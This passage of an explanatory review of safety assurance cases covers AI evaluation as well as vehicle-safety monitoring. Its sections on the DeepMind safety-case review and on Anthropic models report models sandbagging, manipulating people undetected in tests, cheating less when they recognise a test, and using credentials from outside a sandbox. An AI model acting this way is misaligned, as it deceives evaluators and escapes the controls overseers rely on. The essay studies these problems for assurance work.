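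3. Only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support. Two others are weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.
4. Tests that look only at behaviour can't provide enough assurance for severe harm, where safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of about 1 in 1,000,000,000. A sufficiently stealthy model would also defeat tests of stealth, and DeepMind has no way to tell when that happens.
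5. The awareness tests measure action. A model that notices an opportunity and ignores it gets the same result as one that never notices.
6. DeepMind gives no argument that behavioural tests are sufficient as a method.

The sixth criticism would still apply even if DeepMind fixed the tests. With 100 varied tests of awareness, readers would still need a reason to believe that a model that fails them all lacks the ability. Older industries combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, reasons for the design and independent assessment, while DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests. DeepMind could begin to fill this gap by training a model to hide a known ability and giving it to evaluators who don't know which ability is hidden. If the evaluators usually found it, a negative result on a real model would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

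Some of the other criticisms overlap. The first and fifth both depend on a model that could act but doesn't, so they aren't independent objections, just as the reviewers won't count eleven similar tests as eleven pieces of evidence. The fourth applies to any case that relies on tests alone, however good they are, because confirming a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000,000 would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

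Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use.

DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that it had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind's own paper had also raised many of the reviewers' doubts, including sandbagging, tests that may be too hard or too specific, small and noisy human comparison groups, and models that act faster than people can supervise. DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risk. In DeepMind's defence, the case may have been a research exercise. The reviewers couldn't tell whether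 anyone had used it to approve a deployment, but they judged it as if someone had. They praised its clear structure and openness, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can sandbag deliberately only if it suspects that it is being tested, as recent models often do. This suspicion affects two of the four questions about any technique, relevance and representativeness, because a test no longer resembles real work if the model treats the two differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

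*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card's figures on how often these models appear to act on a belief that they are being tested. In an audit of test conversations, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of the conversations, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

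One small experiment has measured the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. peralice calls the result very tentative.

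An example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose that a model cheats in 34% of the runs it takes for real work and 7% of those it takes for tests. If it sees through 43% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure

0.57 × 0.34 + 0.43 × 0.07 ≈ 0.22,

or 22% instead of 34%. If it sees through all of them, the evaluator will measure 7%. Someone who knows only the 43% can't correct the result.

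Test recognition also makes improvements harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside it in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The rate may have fallen because the newer model behaves better or because it is better at recognizing the test.

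Test awareness shaped Opus 5.5's choices about as often as it shaped Mythos 5.1's, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. Recognising a test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between models. This is weak evidence, because the recognition rates come from the audit and a model may recognise the sandbox scenarios as tests more or less often than the audit ones.

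### Weak elicitation and tests that models outgrow

Weak elicitation affects the question about faults, since a test can't reveal an ability that the evaluators fail to bring out. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 5% of independent attempts. An evaluator who gives it one attempt at each of ten similar tasks has a 60% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who makes 100 attempts on one target has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. The evaluator could reduce the risk of missing the ability by allowing as many attempts as a determined attacker would make.

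Tools and memory can also add abilities that the model lacks by itself. DeepMind mainly tested the model alone, mostly in single sessions, but an employee might give it passwords, internal documents and notes from earlier sessions. Evaluators who leave out parts of the system that people will use have to argue that those parts make no difference.

An inability claim needs failures as evidence, so even well-elicited tests stop being useful for it once a model solves nearly all of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has faced this problem when measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to create new ones. In November, Kinniment,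 Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Longer tasks are harder to calibrate because someone has to find out how long people need to complete them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 20-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Forecasters can therefore rely on the trend, but a developer who claims that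 a model is below some threshold today has to use the less reliable estimate of the horizon itself.

METR also tried tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures could support an inability claim about research judgement. But the developer would have to justify extrapolating from these tasks to the research that worries people, and show that a model with poor judgement can't make up for it by trying many ideas.

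### Proposals for organising the evidence

In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to keep track of such varied evidence. Lee and colleagues sort it into seven families, including test results, formal methods, expert judgement and field data. They also classify claims and arguments, and offer reusable patterns for four recurring problems: abilities discovered only through testing, a lack of known correct answers, frequent updates, and decisions about acceptable risk. They apply the approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

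A reviewer could use this classification to see at once that DeepMind's case drew almost all its evidence about the model from one family. But the classification doesn't show how much evidence is enough, and a case can draw on seven families and still be weak if the evidence from each is weak.

For agents, Huang proposes a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Each entry also records the system and the strength of the claim. In the study of the telephone company's agent, seven of 20 rules count as established, but only for the recorded runs. The overall risk that the agent will break some rule in use is unaddressed, because none of the methods can put an upper limit on it.

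The ledger also prevents a tempting mistake. Most benchmarks check only whether an agent achieved the right outcome, and a low failure rate on such a check may seem to limit how often the agent breaks rules. Huang shows what is missing:

P(rule broken) ≤ P(outcome check fails) + P(rule broken, but outcome check passes).

If the outcome check fails in 2% of runs and nobody has measured the last term, the agent could still break a rule in every run, and repeating the outcome check wouldn't rule that out.

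Assessors also need records that show what an agent did and why. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 artificial cases to test whether an agent's records establish facts such as who acted, with what authority and on what basis. A check that only confirmed that a log existed wrongly treated the records as sufficient in 75% of cases. Solozobov's own method never made this mistake, but its average accuracy was only about 56%. Solozobov degraded the records on purpose, so the 75% figure is not an estimate for real logs. A company that cites its logs as evidence should still check that they establish the specific facts in question.

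### What the EU code and company reports ask for

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable ones. Developers who sign that chapter must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate this reasoning. Their evaluations must be valid and reproducible, with elicitation strong enough to minimise both underestimates and sandbagging. These requirements would have made DeepMind address the first of the six criticisms. However, the code leaves developers to define acceptable risk themselves and sets no minimum level of confidence.

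Company reports contain examples of this reasoning. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. But "low" is as vague as the phrase "fair chance" in the Bay of Pigs planning.

For the 5.2 models, Anthropic again assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security reports that the assessment drew on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings. This partly answers the objection that behavioural tests are not enough, since a model has less reason to suspect a test while doing real work. But a list of methods is not an argument until readers also know which doubt each method settles and whether one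 mistake could undermine several of them.

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claim directly. Anthropic has set a threshold for when its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the review, using internal data and interviews. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

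If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast, just under Anthropic's own threshold. At the ends of METR's range, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that companies have to keep some evidence confidential. They recommend that developers disclose that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers.

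## Keeping the argument valid after release

An assurance case describes a system and its surroundings as they were when the evidence was collected, and either can change afterwards. The operator of the hypothetical bus may extend the route past a school, or the developers may retrain the detector. Someone may also discover a kind of failure that was present from the start. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a claim can become invalid without an obvious failure, and lists less noticeable causes, such as recalibrated sensors, new firmware and new kinds of user.

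Some claims have a foreseeable expiry date. In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, the probability of use outside the intended scope grows over time as signs and streets change. Suppose that tests support a failure probability of 0.0015 within the intended scope, the target is 0.002, and the probability of use outside the scope starts at zero and grows by 0.0001 a month. If the component always fails outside the scope, the claim that it meets the target stops holding after about five months.

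### Deciding in advance what would withdraw a claim

UL 4600 introduced safety performance indicators for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. A result beyond the threshold counts against that claim. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as low-confidence detections, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

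For the bus with a separate lidar stop, the operator could write:

| Signal | Assumption it checks | Result that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses in the lidar's log | The camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people | 8 or more in 3,000 encounters |
| Footage from roadside cameras | The lidar finds nearly everyone the camera misses | One person whom both sensors missed |
| Time of each encounter | Dusk is as rare as the operational profile says | More than one encounter in six at dusk |
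| Daily image of a test pattern at the depot | The camera works as it did in the trials | Lower contrast than in any trial |
| Weekly sample of recordings | The trials included everyone the bus meets | A new kind of road user in more than 1 in 2,000 encounters |

The limit for dusk comes from the earlier example of a detector that misses people 25 times as often at dusk as by day. Its average miss rate reaches 1 in 1,000 when a sixth of encounters happen at dusk, so the claim can fail even if the detector gets no worse.

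The limit of 8 is a compromise. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 people would reach it in about 1% of such periods, and one that misses 5 in 1,000 would reach it in about 98%. If the limit were 4, the first detector would reach it in about 35% of periods. The operator could use 4 misses as a reason to investigate and 8 as a reason to take the bus off the road. Somebody must have the authority to remove the bus without a meeting, because people can find reasons to wait after a bad result.

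### CUBICS: a separate opinion for each situation

A single miss rate for the whole operating domain can hide a dangerous condition, as in the night-rain example. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate estimate for each situation and updating it with data from operation. The data could come from shadow mode, in which a component runs on the vehicle but its output does not affect the driving.

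The method has four steps:

1. Choose features of the surroundings, such as rain, wind and time of day. Every combination of their values is a situation.
2. For each situation, hold an opinion in subjective logic about whether the component meets its guarantee there.
3. After each success or failure, update the opinion for the situation in which it happened. If the situation is uncertain, divide the result. With an 80% probability of one situation and 20% of another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.
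4. Weight the opinions by how often the situations occur, to get one overall opinion.

Herd and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with eight situations, defined by three features with two values each. They gave each situation a known failure rate, started with almost complete uncertainty about the rates, and simulated 5,000 cycles of operation. The estimates converged on the true rates but stayed less certain for rare situations. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. However, the true situation was always known, so the simulation did not test the division of results in step 3.

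They then trained a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K and divided its validation images by weather and time of day. These were labelled images, not shadow-mode data. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
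| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure doesn't show the weakness in fog. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case as needing more data, but the data already support the conclusion that the detector performs worse in fog. If the 22 people were independent trials, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 10% to 44%, well below the recall on clear days. An operator should keep the detector out of such fog while collecting more images.

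When Herd and colleagues recombined the estimates for the separate situations, overall recall was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate. They regard the pooled estimate as overconfident. That conclusion is doubtful if the images reflect the mix of conditions in service, because the pooled count then already allows for chance in both which situations occur and how the detector performs in each. The separate estimates are more useful when the mix changes. For example, if a tenth of encounters took place in fog at dawn or dusk, recall would fall to about 61%, which the operator could calculate without new tests.

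The starting assumption matters only where data are scarce. Changing the assumed recall from 50% to 10% or 90% moves the estimate for fog to 22% or 28%, and hardly changes the one for clear days. The foggy-night images contained only one truck, which the detector missed. The method estimates recall for those nights at 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which mainly shows that engineers need to collect more data.

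Misread context is a more serious problem. To simulate a sensor misjudging the weather, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into other situations. The estimates for snowy nights changed moderately, and those for foggy dawns changed visibly even with small errors. They report that uncertainty rose, and conclude that such errors make the situations look more alike without creating false precision. But by their formula, uncertainty falls whenever results are added. Moving 1% of the clear-day results into foggy dawns would raise the estimated recall there from 25% to 51% and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. Moving 10% would give 63% and 0.004, hiding the weakness in fog.

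The rule for dividing results can cause the same problem even if the weather sensor's probabilities are correct. If each of the 4,242 clear-day results counts as 1% fog, the estimate for fog will include the equivalent of 42 clear-day results. A person should therefore check the recordings behind the estimate for any rare and dangerous situation.

The number of situations also grows quickly, since ten features with three values each give 59,049. And the method gives old results as much weight as new ones. Suppose the bus's detector has missed 50 people in 100,000 encounters when its camera begins to fail, and it then misses 10 in the next 1,000. The total is 60 in 101,000, still within the target of 1 in 1,000, although the recent rate is ten times the target. The operator's table avoids this by using a fixed period of 3,000 encounters.

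### Updating confidence while the system runs

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues connect indicators directly to the confidence in a safety argument. Their example is a camera-based detector of traffic cones that helps a car recognise roadworks. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. The corresponding opinion has a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add uncertainty because the test data may be flawed.

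During operation, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Combining these results with the old ones without the added uncertainty would make the argument very slow to react. Even ten violations in ten frames would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.952.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore update confidence by first adding the new results to the old ones, which reduces uncertainty, and then moving some belief to disbelief in proportion to the share of violations. As a result, confidence rises gradually during periods without violations and drops as soon as one occurs.

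In driving-simulator tests of the rule, belief in the claim dropped when some cones hid others and the detector missed several, then recovered slowly. After a drive with repeated violations, the opinion had lower belief and less uncertainty. Belief rose in a drive without violations. Considerable uncertainty remained after a short drive at night.

The rule behaved as they intended, but they report no rate of false alarms and no test of whether it would have prevented an accident. Because of the extra penalty, the result is also no longer an ordinary probability, as they acknowledge. A belief of 0.9 after a penalty doesn't mean that the claim has a 90% chance of being true, so assessors shouldn't use it to calculate risk. It can still serve as an alarm. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting when disbelief passes a limit, and requiring a drop to last for a minimum period so that the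 system doesn't switch back and forth. That delay is acceptable when deciding whether to retrain, but would be too long when deciding whether to brake.

The monitor also got the position of every cone from the simulator. A car on a real road doesn't have that information, and if its detector misses a cone, a monitor that relies on the same camera may miss it too. The method assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, but a hidden cone may stay hidden for several groups.

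### What a new version does to old evidence

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. Evidence from the old system can still count if there is reason to believe the new one is no worse. For example, a system with an added independent safety device should fail only where the old one did. Repairing a known defect will probably improve the system, but some repairs introduce new faults, so engineers can use the record of similar repairs to judge how confident to be in the improvement.

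Retraining is harder to defend in this way because it can change the network's response to any input. The bus's developers could look at their record of earlier retrainings. If 18 of 20 did not raise the miss rate, they have some grounds for being 90% confident that the next one won't either.

Confidence that a new context is no worse than the old one transfers less evidence than one might expect. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate an example for a self-driving car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer. The assessors want to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They start out 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure,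 the lowest confidence in the claim consistent with these beliefs is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off. The 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

How much the old version's mileage counts toward the new version depends heavily on how confident assessors are that the change did no harm. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that the old mileage counts in full if they are certain. If they are 99% confident, the new version needs no testing at all for some range of old mileage. Developers who want to skip testing therefore have a strong incentive to claim 99% confidence.

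A better component can even make the whole system less safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions along the way. A separate monitor used lidar to brake before a collision. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, then replayed the crashes with the monitor switched on. In the scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles, the results for two of the versions were:

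| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version drove better by itself, but its remaining mistakes were harder for the monitor to correct. Across all traffic conditions, combining the new crash rate with the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%. These cars crashed far too often to resemble a real product, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

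It bears directly on the bus. If retraining halves the camera's misses but removes only those that the lidar would have caught anyway, the bus as a whole is no safer. The lidar now fails in 2 of 1,000 camera misses instead of 1, although nobody has touched it. The evidence for the bus therefore divides like this:

| Evidence | After the detector is retrained |
|---|---|
| Recorded encounters and their labels | Keep them and run the new version on them, unless developers used them in retraining |
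| Figures on who uses the route and when | Keep while the route and its users stay the same |
| Fog-chamber tests of the visibility sensor | Keep if the new version needs no better visibility |
| Trials of camera and lidar together | Repeat in situations where the new version fails |
| Check on the bus's own computer | Repeat |
| Operating record of the old version | Limited support, with an argument that the new version is no worse |

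*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local checks if the component still meets its contract with the rest of the system. The simulated car gives reason not to rely on this too readily, because the evidence about the monitor was out of date even though the car's network did the same job through the same connections.

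Good records make it easier to find such items. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes giving each piece of evidence a version number and a list of its inputs, so that a program can find every result that depends on an old version. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and sets priorities by cost and importance to safety. Neither method can find a dependency that nobody recorded, such as the lidar's dependence on the camera's behavior.

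*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the version of a language-model service as the model together with its system prompt, retrieval, filters and request routing. It recommends listing, with every claim, the changes that would trigger a new assessment. A business that rents the model can check for unannounced changes by regularly running a fixed set of its own tests.

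The bus's developers can test a new version in shadow mode while the old one drives. In 300 hours it would encounter about 3,000 people without putting any of them at risk. Reviewing only the encounters in which the versions disagree saves work, but it can't reveal people whom both fail to detect. Shadow mode may also make the new version look better than it is, because if the old version slows the bus early, the new one gets more images of the person before the 10-metre mark than it would if it were driving.

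### When nothing seems to go wrong

A record without failures is evidence of safety only if failures would have been recorded. If the lidar's log records a tenth of the camera's misses, 30,000 encounters without a recorded miss support no stronger a claim than 3,000 fully checked encounters without a miss. The operator can test part of the logging process by feeding blank images to a shadow copy of the detector and counting how many of the resulting misses reach the log. Finding the camera's misses of people the lidar can't detect still requires roadside footage or staged trials.

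Accidents are too rare to be the main signal. The bus is allowed 1 dangerous miss in 100,000 hours. If it runs 4,000 hours a year and is ten times as dangerous as allowed, it has a 67% chance of getting through its first year without one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose a gradual release, in which safe operation on a small scale supports each extension. This limits the harm while evidence is scarce, but an update interrupts the accumulation of evidence. Salako and Muhammad's results likewise apply only between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings.

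They also examine what happens when one failure follows a long run of successes. In one example, assessors whose log doesn't record whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger seem to need only about a thousandth as many successes to regain their confidence as they would if they took the type of failure into account. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of further successes is enough. The bus operator should therefore record the type of failure and the conditions in which it occurred, and decide before release whether it can reinstate a withdrawn claim after a period without failures or only after somebody has found and removed the cause.
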